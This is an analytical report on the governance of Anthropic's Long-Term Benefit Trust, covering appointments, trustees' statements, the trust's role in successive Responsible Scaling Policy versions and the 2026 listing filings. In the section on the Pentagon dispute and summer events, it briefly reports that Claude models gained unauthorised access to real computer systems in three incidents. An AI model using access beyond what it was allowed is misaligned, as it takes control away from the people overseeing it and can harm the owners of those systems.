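The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, one of the best-known comparisons of AI companies. In summer 2025 the index gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and cited its public benefit corporation structure as a sign of commitment to good governance. Anthropic itself had considered that legal structure insufficient without the trust.

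The Future of Life Institute also separately measures how companies are organised. Its *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists among its sources Anthropic's 2023 announcement and its post on the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, as a trustee. The OpenAI sources include the company's own pages, a campaign against its restructuring, and an article in Fortune. An assessor who worked from the two Anthropic posts would learn how the company describes the trust and the name of one trustee, but none of the thresholds that had been on file in Delaware for years.

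Critics also complained about this lack of detail. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, includes the summary of a long critique that calls the trust and the board weak, open to investors' influence and opaque. The first two charges are hard to test without the trust agreement, and the charge of opacity is largely about outsiders' inability to test them.

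By mid-2026 people had a more practical reason to ask, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A commenter returned to Stein-Perlman's 2024 essay and tried to work out which directors the company was counting when it announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. The commenter first guessed Chris Liddell, a recent arrival whose announcement had not mentioned the trust. Stein-Perlman thought Daniela Amodei was more likely. He believed her seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and the trustees had left her in it, and he pointed to the page of the old charter that sets out the seats. The commenter agreed that she was more likely. But Anthropic had not named the directors it was counting, so two well-informed people were still inferring the answer from a two-year-old version of the charter, and the board had added seats since then.

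The same commenter counted only three trustees and wondered whether a supermajority of investors had voted to make the trust smaller. Empty seats are a much more likely explanation, since the trust had been short of trustees before. But Anthropic had not published the agreement or, as far as the commenter could tell, promised to announce changes to it, so outsiders could not be sure.

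## Appointments and trustees' public statements, 2024 to 2026

A new director is harder to keep secret than the trust agreement. Between May 2024 and October 2026, Anthropic announced four new directors and four new trustees, and most of the announcements came with short remarks by trustees. These announcements and remarks are most of what the public has seen of the trust's work.

| Date | Event | The trust's part, as announced | Reason a trustee gave |
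|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2024 | Jay Kreps becomes a director | The trust appointed him | Expertise and leadership to guide the company's growth |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings becomes a director | The trust appointed him | Leadership, philanthropy, commitment to AI's social challenges |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine becomes a trustee | Existing trustees chose him, in consultation with Anthropic | National security experience |
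| 21 January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar becomes a trustee; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | Existing trustees chose him, in consultation with Anthropic | Background in law, governance and international affairs |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell becomes a director | Not stated | None |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan becomes a director | The trust appointed him | Record of handling new science responsibly |
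| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke becomes a trustee | Existing trustees chose him, in consultation with Anthropic | Expertise, independence and judgment |
| 4 August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic | The trust will choose a successor | None |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs becomes a trustee | Anthropic said he had joined | Experience of leading large scientific projects |

### The four directors

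Kreps was the first director the trust elected, though Anthropic did not point this out. In its post about him, Anthropic wrote that the trust had appointed him, but mostly explained how he would help it build products for business customers. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said he was confident Kreps would guide the company through its growth while upholding its commitment to safety. We learn little from this about why the trustees chose him. The commercial reasons may have been theirs, or only the company's reasons for welcoming him.

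Shah was more direct about Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, saying in remarks Anthropic published that the trust had appointed him for his leadership experience, philanthropic work and commitment to addressing the challenges AI poses for society. This is probably the clearest explanation a trustee has given for electing someone, although the same reasons would apply to quite a few other wealthy executives. Anthropic also wrote that the trust was continuing to build a board with diverse expertise, which suggests that the trustees considered the board as a whole when they filled the seat.

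The post about Liddell, a former White House official, is different because Anthropic (2026) did not name who appointed him or include a comment from a trustee. It wrote only that he had "been appointed" to the board. Anthropic reminded readers that stockholders and the trust both elect directors and linked to the 2023 announcement for details, but neither page shows whether stockholders or the trust elected Liddell.

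Two months later Anthropic said the trust had also appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Shah said that Narasimhan had spent his career stewarding scientific advances responsibly, and that the trustees wanted that perspective on the board.

None of the four posts mentions other candidates, a vote among the trustees, or who first suggested the appointee. The trustees must consult Anthropic's executives about new trustees, but Anthropic did not say whether they had done so about the directors. Few organisations name the candidates they reject. Anthropic could still have said, without embarrassing anybody, whether a trustee, an executive or a recruiter had proposed the appointee.

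In the posts, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, welcomed all four directors. Her praise is weak evidence that the company got the people it wanted, since she would presumably have been polite about a director she had opposed.

The posts also left out what each director would do on the board. Some of this came out in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing published in The Standard, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee and Hastings was the lead independent director. So the trust had chosen at least one of the two members of the committee closest to its concerns, but the public learned of his committee role six months after his appointment.

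### When the trust could elect directors, and when it did

The trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. Kreps joined the board some months after autumn 2023, the date Vox gave for the first seat. According to the schedule TIME reported, the trust gained its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. Hastings, the second director Anthropic credited to the trust, joined in May 2025, about ten months after the second seat became available.

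For most of that time the board had a vacant seat. In the post about Kreps, Anthropic also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy. He held one of the seats that Vox had said would pass to the trust. After he left, the board had four directors until Hastings joined. If Muehlhauser's seat passed to the trust in July 2024, the trustees could have filled it at any point in those ten months without removing anyone.

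Neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have explained these delays in public. The reasons Anthropic gave in 2023 for its slow start covered only the period before the first election was due. One possible cause is a shortage of trustees, since the trust had only three members from April 2024 until Fontaine joined in June 2025. But those three elected both Kreps and Hastings, so the vacancies did not make an election impossible.

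The third seat is harder to trace. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic wrote that trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority" of the board. It listed seven directors, so a majority was four, but it had credited only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan to the trust. The fourth is either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, whose seat Vox had also said would pass to the trust. (The other two directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, who joined the board as an investor.)

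The order in which the directors joined makes it possible to test each candidate:

| Board after each appointment | Trust's directors if Liddell is the fourth | Trust's directors if Daniela Amodei is the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings, May 2025 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Liddell, February 2026 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Narasimhan, April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

If Liddell is the fourth, the trust's directors first became a majority in April 2026, which fits the natural meaning of "now". If Daniela Amodei is the fourth, they were already a majority in May 2025 and lost it when Liddell joined. It would be odd for Anthropic to announce their second majority and not their first. "Trust-appointed" would also be a strange description of her, since she is a co-founder and was on the board before the trust could elect anyone. But Anthropic credited the trust in its other three posts about directors and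 had no obvious reason to leave it out of the post about Liddell. On the wording of the posts alone, Liddell seems somewhat more likely, although Stein-Perlman thought it was Daniela Amodei.

If the trustees chose Liddell for the trust's third seat, they took about fifteen months to use it, but if they left Daniela Amodei in that seat, they may have made their decision in November 2024.

Anthropic's count also implies that the trust had gained a fourth seat since 2024, because the count includes four directors appointed by the trust and the 2024 charter gave it only three seats. Anthropic presumably amended the charter when it enlarged the board. The change would have preserved the trust's majority, so Anthropic had little reason to hide it, but it did not mention a fourth seat in its posts about Liddell and Narasimhan.

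Even careful readers could lose track of how far the trust's power had grown. In an October 2026 Fortune article, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board, but later in the article he wrote that it could elect a growing share and "eventually a majority". Anthropic had announced six months earlier that the majority was in place.

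### How the trust gained new members

Anthropic presented the first three new trustees as the trust's own appointments. It wrote that the trust had announced Fontaine's appointment, and it used similar words for Cuéllar and Bernanke. But all three announcements appeared on Anthropic's website with praise from its executives, and it isn't clear whether the trustees wrote any of the text apart from their own remarks.

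Journalists often credited the company instead. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Anthropic nombra al jurista mexicano Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar como fideicomisario de IA* (2026) attributed both the statement and the appointment to Anthropic. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had named Stubbs to the trust, while CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported more neutrally that Anthropic said he had joined. After Bernanke's appointment, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which drew on a Bloomberg report, said the company planned to appoint a fifth trustee, although under the published rules the trustees make that choice. The reporters were probably using shorthand, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic picks the people who oversee it.

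The posts about Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke all repeat the consultation rule that Morley and colleagues described in 2023. Anthropic has not said what happened in any consultation, such as whether its executives suggested or objected to a candidate.

Fontaine revealed a little more, saying that his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had made clear to him that Anthropic took the implications of AI seriously. He presumably had these conversations before he accepted, so both executives had probably met him while he was still a candidate. They may have been interviewing him or trying to persuade him to accept after the trustees had already chosen him.

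The post about Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has the most detail on the terms of the job. Anthropic wrote that trustees hold no equity, do not share in the company's profits, and receive pay only for their time and service, but it still did not say how much they are paid.

Renewals are the least visible part of this process, because Anthropic's posts about the trust's membership never mention a re-election. Bahl and Robinson stayed from September 2023 until January 2026. If terms still lasted one year, the trustees must have re-elected each of them at least twice, and Shah as well. The posts don't show whether the trustees seriously considered replacing anyone at those votes or simply renewed everybody.

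The trust has also been short of members since December 2023. Going by the announced dates, it had three trustees when each of the four new directors, including Liddell, joined the board. Depending on the voting rules in the trust agreement, two trustees may have been enough to choose a director. Stubbs's arrival brought the trust back to four members, and Kahn reported that one seat was still vacant.

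### What trustees have said

Trustees' public statements have mostly been about the trust's purpose. In April 2026, Shah said the trust's role is to appoint directors who will make sure Anthropic responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders with its public benefit mission. Bernanke said the company's structure was meant to try to ensure that AI's long-run benefits to humanity far outweigh its risks. When Cuéllar joined, he called the trust a thoughtful way to keep decisions about powerful systems grounded in the public interest. Stubbs told Fortune that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help ensure that AI is developed for humanity's long-term benefit.

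In these statements, the trustees endorse the trust's purpose and describe the trust much as the company does. Most of the statements add little to the 2023 announcement.

Trustees have said much less about how the trust works, though Shah has indicated what he looks for in a trustee. In January 2026 he said that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed people who understood this. In July he said the trust wanted expertise, independence and sound judgment. He also said that Bahl and Robinson had helped build the trust "from the ground up", including by working on the appointments of Kreps and Hastings, but he did not describe their work on those appointments.

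Fontaine said that the trust helps Anthropic's leaders "navigate critical decisions". By this description, the trustees advise the executives at least some of the time. He did not give an example of a decision or say what happens when the leaders don't take the advice.

Anthropic's own description of the trust has also come to emphasize advice more. In 2023 the company focused on the trust's power to elect directors, and said the board would benefit from the trustees' insights. In its posts about Fontaine and Cuéllar, it said the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leadership. By July 2026 Anthropic was calling the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and wrote that trustees advise on critical decisions, particularly those involving risks and effects on society.

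The published rules don't limit the trustees to electing directors, so this may only be a fuller account of what they had always done. But advising makes the trust's work harder to assess, because the advice may never become public.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other areas of its work. This is the most specific public description of what an individual trustee will do, but it doesn't show how he would find out about a risky decision or object to it.

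No trustee appears to have said publicly how often the trust meets, what information it receives, whether the company has ever refused a request, or whether the trustees have ever opposed a company plan. General web and news searches on the trust, its appointments, Shah and Cuéllar found only remarks trustees made for announcements. These searches covered the other trustees less thoroughly, so they could easily have missed a talk or a podcast.

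### Trustees who left

Former trustees might be freer to describe the trust than serving ones. Five people have left, and the searches found public statements that three of them made when they left. The searches found no such statement from the other two, Matheny and Christiano, and neither seems to have published an account of his time on the trust.

Bahl and Robinson each gave a farewell statement in Anthropic's January 2026 post. Bahl said the company's leaders had impressed her with how seriously they approached safety and benefits to society. Robinson praised the commitment of the leaders and the trustees, and said it had endured as the company grew. Both had watched the company for more than two years, so their good opinion is worth something. But people rarely criticise an organisation in a farewell on its own website, and neither gave an example of the company giving anything up because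 of this commitment.

Robinson also said he was grateful that Anthropic remained in the hands of leaders who cared deeply about its mission. This is reassuring about the leaders but less informative about the trust, which exists to keep directors accountable even if the company's leaders later care less about the mission.

Anthropic wrote that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". It did not say whether they had chosen to leave or the trustees had decided not to renew their terms, or why two people had left and only one had joined.

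Cuéllar's departure was different because he went to work for Anthropic. Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that he would be the company's first chief global affairs officer and would report to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Anthropic wrote in its own post that he had stepped down from the trust and that the trustees would select a successor under their "normal process", which it did not describe. His statement covered democracy and AI policy but did not mention his six months as a trustee. Shah did not comment in the post. The post doesn't give the day Cuéllar stopped being a trustee, so outsiders cannot tell whether he took part in the trust's work while he was discussing the job.

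### The Pentagon dispute, the summer incidents and the calls to slow down

Anthropic had wanted the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events and long-range questions, and several arose in 2026. The company was in a dispute with the US government that included what Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, called a Pentagon blacklist. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. There were also prominent calls to slow AI development.

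The searches found no comment on any of these events from the trust or a serving trustee. However, none of the searches named the events. A trustee could have answered a question about the Pentagon in an interview mainly about something else, and the searches would probably have missed it. It is safer to conclude that the trust issued no prominent statement than that its members said nothing.

Anthropic's posts from this period show who was speaking for the company. After the July incidents, it published the changes it had made and said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cuéllar, who had been a trustee until that summer, took charge of Anthropic's relations with governments. Any comments he has made about those disputes since August 2026 have been as an Anthropic executive.

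The trustees had at least one convenient occasion to comment on the incidents. Shah and Stubbs both gave statements to the press when Stubbs joined in October, less than three months after Anthropic's disclosure. In the remarks that Kahn quotes, Shah talked about Stubbs's experience running scientific collaborations, and Stubbs talked about using AI in his research and the hard questions it had raised for him as a teacher.

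## The trust in Anthropic's safety policy and risk reports

The most detailed public account of the trustees' advisory role is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on assessing and limiting the catastrophic risks of its models. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023 and has changed the trust's role in it several times.

The policy contains Anthropic's promise to consult the trustees, but it does not show whether Anthropic has consulted them. Even a record of a consultation would not show that the consultation changed a decision.

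### The first version, 2023

The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic announced the trust. In it, Anthropic (2023) made three promises that involved the trustees:

- The board would approve changes to the policy only after consulting them.
- The company would promptly share the results of its safety evaluations with them and the board.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would send both bodies a report every quarter that noted any deficiencies, and would tell them sooner about a substantial failure.

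None of these gives the trustees a veto, so the directors could approve a change even after hearing that every trustee opposed it. The quarterly report was still useful because the trustees would learn what was going wrong without having to know what to ask.

Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, who was a trustee, and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models, with developing the framework it followed for the policy. It said they also advised on its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive unaided. Christiano therefore probably influenced the policy through his work outside the trust, but that doesn't show that Anthropic consulted the trustees as a body.

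### Reports before each release

By version 2.2 of the policy, in May 2025, the trustees were due to receive a report before Anthropic released a notably more capable model. Staff had to argue in writing either that the model was too weak to need stronger safeguards or that those safeguards were in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. Anthropic promised that if they went ahead, they would share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

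This gave the trustees a chance to object before a release, but the policy set no minimum notice, so an email an hour beforehand would have met the rule.

Version 2.2 of the policy no longer promised the trustees a quarterly report, and under it the Responsible Scaling Officer told only the board about breaches. Anthropic most likely made this change in version 2.0, in October 2024, since its change log describes the next two versions as revisions to capability thresholds and security standards. The entry for version 2.0 mentions new internal governance procedures, but a reader would have to compare the documents to discover that the trustees had lost the promised report. The trustees could still ask for the information under their separate agreement with the company, or hear about a breach from a director.

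On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. A second opinion would therefore have been useful. The rules then in force entitled the trustees to see the underlying report before the release, but Anthropic did not say in its update whether they had received it or what they thought of its reasoning.

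### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The original policy had committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if the necessary security was not ready. But a footnote allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

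Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 it clarified that it also remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

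The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what the trustees receive, and when. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Under the rewritten policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then promptly share it and their decisions with the board and the trust. The reports are not tied to releases, so Anthropic could release a model and send the trustees the Risk Report covering it some months later. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis in the meantime, for example in a system card (the document it issues with each new model). The rewrite did not require Anthropic to show the trustees this analysis before the release.

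The trust also gained its first veto under the policy. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already create it. For example, the trustees would have to agree if Anthropic concluded that a model could seriously help somebody build a biological weapon, but wanted to proceed because a competitor was already selling an equally dangerous model. The footnote in version 2.2 had allowed similar reasoning without requiring the trustees' approval.

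It is unclear how often this veto would apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the veto as applying when a decision is partly based on marginal risk. The policy's wording is narrower, since it requires marginal risk analysis to play a "major role" in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so may decide whether the trustees get a vote.

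The veto is also much easier to remove than the trust's right to elect directors, which the charter protects. The board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could abolish the veto even if every trustee objected. The trustees could then respond by replacing the directors they elect.

### Was the trust consulted on the rewrite?

The rules in force in February required the board to consult the trust before approving version 3.0. In its online changelog, Anthropic called the new version a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a post, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, for its reasoning. The changelog inside the policy is similar. Neither changelog records whether or when Anthropic consulted the trustees, or what they thought about dropping the pledge.

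This is weak evidence that Anthropic skipped the consultation. The entries only list changes to the text. They don't record the board's approval either, and it is hard to believe that the company replaced its main safety policy without it. But a reader of the logs can't tell whether the trustees supported the rewrite, opposed it, or accepted it in return for the new veto.

The date of any consultation matters because the trust's membership changed about five weeks before the rewrite took effect. If Anthropic consulted the trust in February, there were three trustees, including Cuéllar, who had joined a few weeks before. If the consultation began earlier, which seems likely for a comprehensive rewrite, Bahl and Robinson may have contributed before they left. Anthropic could have clarified this in one sentence in the log while keeping the trustees' advice private.

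### New powers over outside review

Version 3.0 gave the trust a limited role in external reviews of Anthropic's work. Anthropic would consult the trustees when choosing reviewers. The trustees could also declare a Risk Report "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions. But the trustees could not force a review by themselves, because one was compulsory only if the report also covered a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic decided which models those were.

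On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy gave the trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The policy requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses, but it does not define "regularly". Anthropic wrote that version 3.2 "formalizes" these briefings, which suggests that it was already giving them. It did not say whether the trustees had asked for the new powers.

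| The trust's role in | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Safety assessments | Receives results promptly | Receives reports before the company moves forward | Receives Risk Reports after executives approve them | Same, plus regular briefings |
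| Failures to follow the policy | Receives quarterly reports, and news of substantial failures sooner | None stated; the board is told | None stated; the board is told | None stated; the board is told |
| External review of Risk Reports | Not applicable | Not applicable | Consulted on reviewers; can declare a report significantly redacted | Can also request a review, and must approve the reviewers |
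| Approval of Risk Reports | Not applicable | Not applicable | Required if marginal risk plays a major role | Same |

The trustees may have to form a view of a Risk Report before they can read an external review of it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

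A review that the trust requests can be public or private, so the trustees could commission a critical review that the public never sees. Their right to approve reviewers applies specifically to reviews of Risk Reports. It would not by itself give them a say in choosing the outside evaluators that Anthropic separately committed in 2026 to embed in the company.

### Did Anthropic follow the procedures?

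Anthropic came closest to answering this in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. None of the shortfalls concerned the trust, which is mildly reassuring because the company was looking for failures and might have listed a missed consultation. But Anthropic did not describe how it had checked whether it met its duties to the trustees. It also did not say whether it had told them about the shortfalls, which the rule on quarterly reports seems to require.

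An outside review may be a better check. Since at least version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could ask the trustees whether they received their reports on time and whether the board consulted them. The current policy does not require Anthropic to publish the results.

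Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) came out under the February rewrite. The company judged the risks low in all four categories it examined, though with substantial uncertainty about novel chemical and biological weapons. It justified continuing mainly because the risks were low, so the new veto probably did not apply. The report's introduction and summary do not mention the trust, which is unsurprising because they mostly cover findings about the models.

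Outsiders can learn more about how one external reviewer affected the process than about how the trustees did. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and published two versions of its review. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and an appendix describes the review process and the differences between the versions. The policy does not call for the trustees to publish anything similar, so they could have demanded large changes to a Risk Report without any sign of it in the final text.

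The clearest statement about whether the trust had used one of its powers came with the next Risk Report, which Anthropic shared on 14 August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) noted that the trust was authorised to request an external review of the report but had not done so, and thought it should at least request one next time. The Next Web also reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the trust had not asked for a review. The article put external review first among three things that would settle the questions the Risk Report raised, and another was an incident that Anthropic had redacted.

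We know from this that the trustees had not used the power, but not whether they had considered it. They had held it for only three and a half months, and the trust had gained one member and lost another in the weeks before the report came out. They may have been satisfied with the report or wanted more time to read it. The policy sets no deadline for a request, so they could apparently still have asked for a review after publication.

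The August report also makes an earlier consultation more important. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report said that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift (help) but do not meet the new threshold. By that description, the models might well have met the old threshold.

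The board had to consult the trust about this change too. Anthropic wrote in the log that the new threshold better tracked the threat it was concerned about, and the trustees may have agreed. But the log doesn't show whether they knew, when the board consulted them, that Anthropic's models might already be over the old threshold.

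## What the stock-market filings disclosed, October and November 2026

Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust had enormous influence over Anthropic and operated under still-undisclosed provisions. Bilanz published his report in German on 22 October 2026 as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*. Anthropic had recently gathered investors to interest them in its stock-market listing, and Francis reported that its executives had talked up the company's soaring revenue and fast-developing technology.

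The pseudonymous LessWrong user loops (2026) had made the same complaint two weeks earlier, on 7 October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The post described a charter that Anthropic had amended a few weeks before, and noted that the trust agreement was not public and that the trust did not have to file anything publicly.

Anthropic filed its registration statement with the SEC on 26 October. It then amended the statement, and in November it filed the final prospectus (Form 424B4) and sold the shares. The first page of the October version warned that the information was incomplete and might change, so the final prospectus is the better guide where the versions differ. All these documents are stronger evidence than a post on the company's website, because people who buy shares can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement.

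### The trust agreement on the exhibit list

The trust agreement appears to be public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the 33 filed with the registration statement. If Exhibit 99.1 is the trust agreement, Anthropic published it 29 months after Stein-Perlman asked for it.

The public probably has the whole text of the trust agreement, but this is an inference from SEC rules and the exhibit's number, and only the exhibit itself can confirm it. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the price of computer chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding. He wrote that every redaction cites the same SEC rule, which lets a company omit information that it treats as private and that is not material to investors. That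 rule applies to material contracts, while the number 99 on the trust agreement marks a different category, for additional exhibits that a company wishes to file.

The category also suggests that Anthropic may have had some choice about whether to file the agreement. It may have decided that investors needed to see it, or the SEC's staff may have asked for it during their review of the confidential draft.

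The exhibit list also includes other documents that people had wanted in 2024, such as the bylaws. Rijo counted five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. He did not mention the voting agreement. Private companies usually end voting agreements when they list their shares, so it may no longer matter much, except to anyone working out who could have changed the trust before the listing.

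He also did not mention the separate agreement that sets out what information the trustees can request from the company and when the company can refuse. Anthropic may have attached it to the trust agreement or included its terms in the new one. If not, outsiders can now read how the trustees are chosen but still have only the lawyers' summary of what information the trustees are entitled to.

The agreement Anthropic filed in October 2026 shows the trust's rules from then on. These may not be the rules that applied when Anthropic told the public in 2023 how the trust worked, or when the trustees elected Jay Kreps in 2024. Companies commonly rewrite their governing documents before they go public, and Anthropic had already amended its charter that autumn.

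### Four seats for the trust, one with a condition

The trust holds a single Class T share. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of an Associated Press story, the trustees vote that share as a unit and cannot sell it. Their vote for a director therefore would not show whether five trustees had agreed or three had outvoted two.

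Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the authorised board. Press accounts of this majority differed. Bilanz reported that the trust fills four of the seven seats. HeadTopics counted three seats for the trust and three for other stockholders, and treated the seventh as a special case. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article whose byline also credits a bot, drew on the final prospectus and counted four seats for the trust, noting that one of them needs an additional approval.

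These accounts fit together if the seventh seat belongs to the trust but comes with a condition:

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One | The trust | The board's nominating committee |
| Three | Stockholders in a general vote, in which the founders' company has 50.1% | Nobody |

The condition applies in both directions. As HeadTopics described it, the trust can neither appoint nor remove the seventh director without the committee's consent, and the founders are expected to control the committee. (The article is not reliable on every detail. It gives the founders 51% of the general vote, where Anthropic's own figure is 50.1%.)

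According to a Reuters report carried by the American news site KSL, Anthropic used a Nasdaq exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic listed, normally requires this committee to consist of independent directors but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board. So the trust's power over the board legally allows an executive to sit on the committee that must approve the trust's fourth director.

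Suppose the trustees decide the company needs a new chief executive. They can replace three directors with people who agree with them, but a board of seven needs four votes, so they would also have to persuade the seventh director or one of the three whom stockholders elect. The trustees cannot remove the seventh director unless the committee agrees, so the threat of removal should work much less well on that director than on the trust's other three.

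The founders have a similar problem, because the three directors elected in the general vote also need a fourth vote. The founders cannot put their own choice in the seventh seat, since the trust elects that director. In a serious dispute, the deciding vote would therefore belong to someone both sides had accepted. This arrangement, which many people would think sensible, gives the trust less than the plain power to elect a majority that Anthropic had said it had since 2023.

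An empty board seat could hurt the trust more than the founders. According to loops, the board had six members on 7 October 2026. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat was vacant, and Kreps was no longer listed as a director. Six directors can split evenly, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

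At that point the trust had the right to fill most of the board's seats, but its directors made up only half of the sitting members. The registration statement's wording allows for this, since "authorized" members include empty seats. If the new charter kept the tie-break, the committee could deny the trust's directors a majority by rejecting every candidate for the seventh seat. The seat would then stay empty, and Dario Amodei would decide ties.

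Liddell was almost certainly the fourth trust-appointed director in the majority that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The same count supports this. The post on LessWrong lists Liddell among the trust's directors and Amodei among those elected by holders of common stock. Zinner dates the trust's right to a fourth seat to February 2026, the month Liddell joined.

### How trustees are chosen and how long they stay

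According to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, the trust has five authorised positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the document. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. Terms last a year and trustees can renew them any number of times, so a trustee's service would routinely end only if the term were not renewed.

The rule for choosing new trustees may have become looser. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing a new trustee. Zinner mentions only that they give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Notice is a weaker requirement than consultation, because trustees can give it after they have decided. Anthropic may have relaxed the rule before the listing, or the agreement may still require consultation and the summary leaves it out. The text of Exhibit 99.1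 should show which is true.

In either case, the trustees now deal with the same small committee on two sensitive appointments. The committee learns in advance whom they want as a trustee, and it can reject their choice for the seventh director. The trustees might compromise on one appointment to get their choice on the other, and outsiders would see only who was appointed.

### What the trust can block

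Bilanz reported that the trust can block important company decisions as well as fill board seats. In the 2023 account, the trustees had a right to advance notice of major actions but no stated right to stop them.

Anthropic wrote on the cover of the registration statement that Class T stock has no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally. The trustees therefore cannot block a merger, for example, by voting against it alongside other stockholders. To block a decision, they would need a separate right of consent in the charter or the trust agreement, or enough directors on the board to vote it down.

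The trust had at least one right of consent before the listing. Loops found a clause in the autumn 2026 charter that allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary common stock, ending its special powers, if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trustees a veto over some Risk Reports, but the board only has to consult them before amending that policy.

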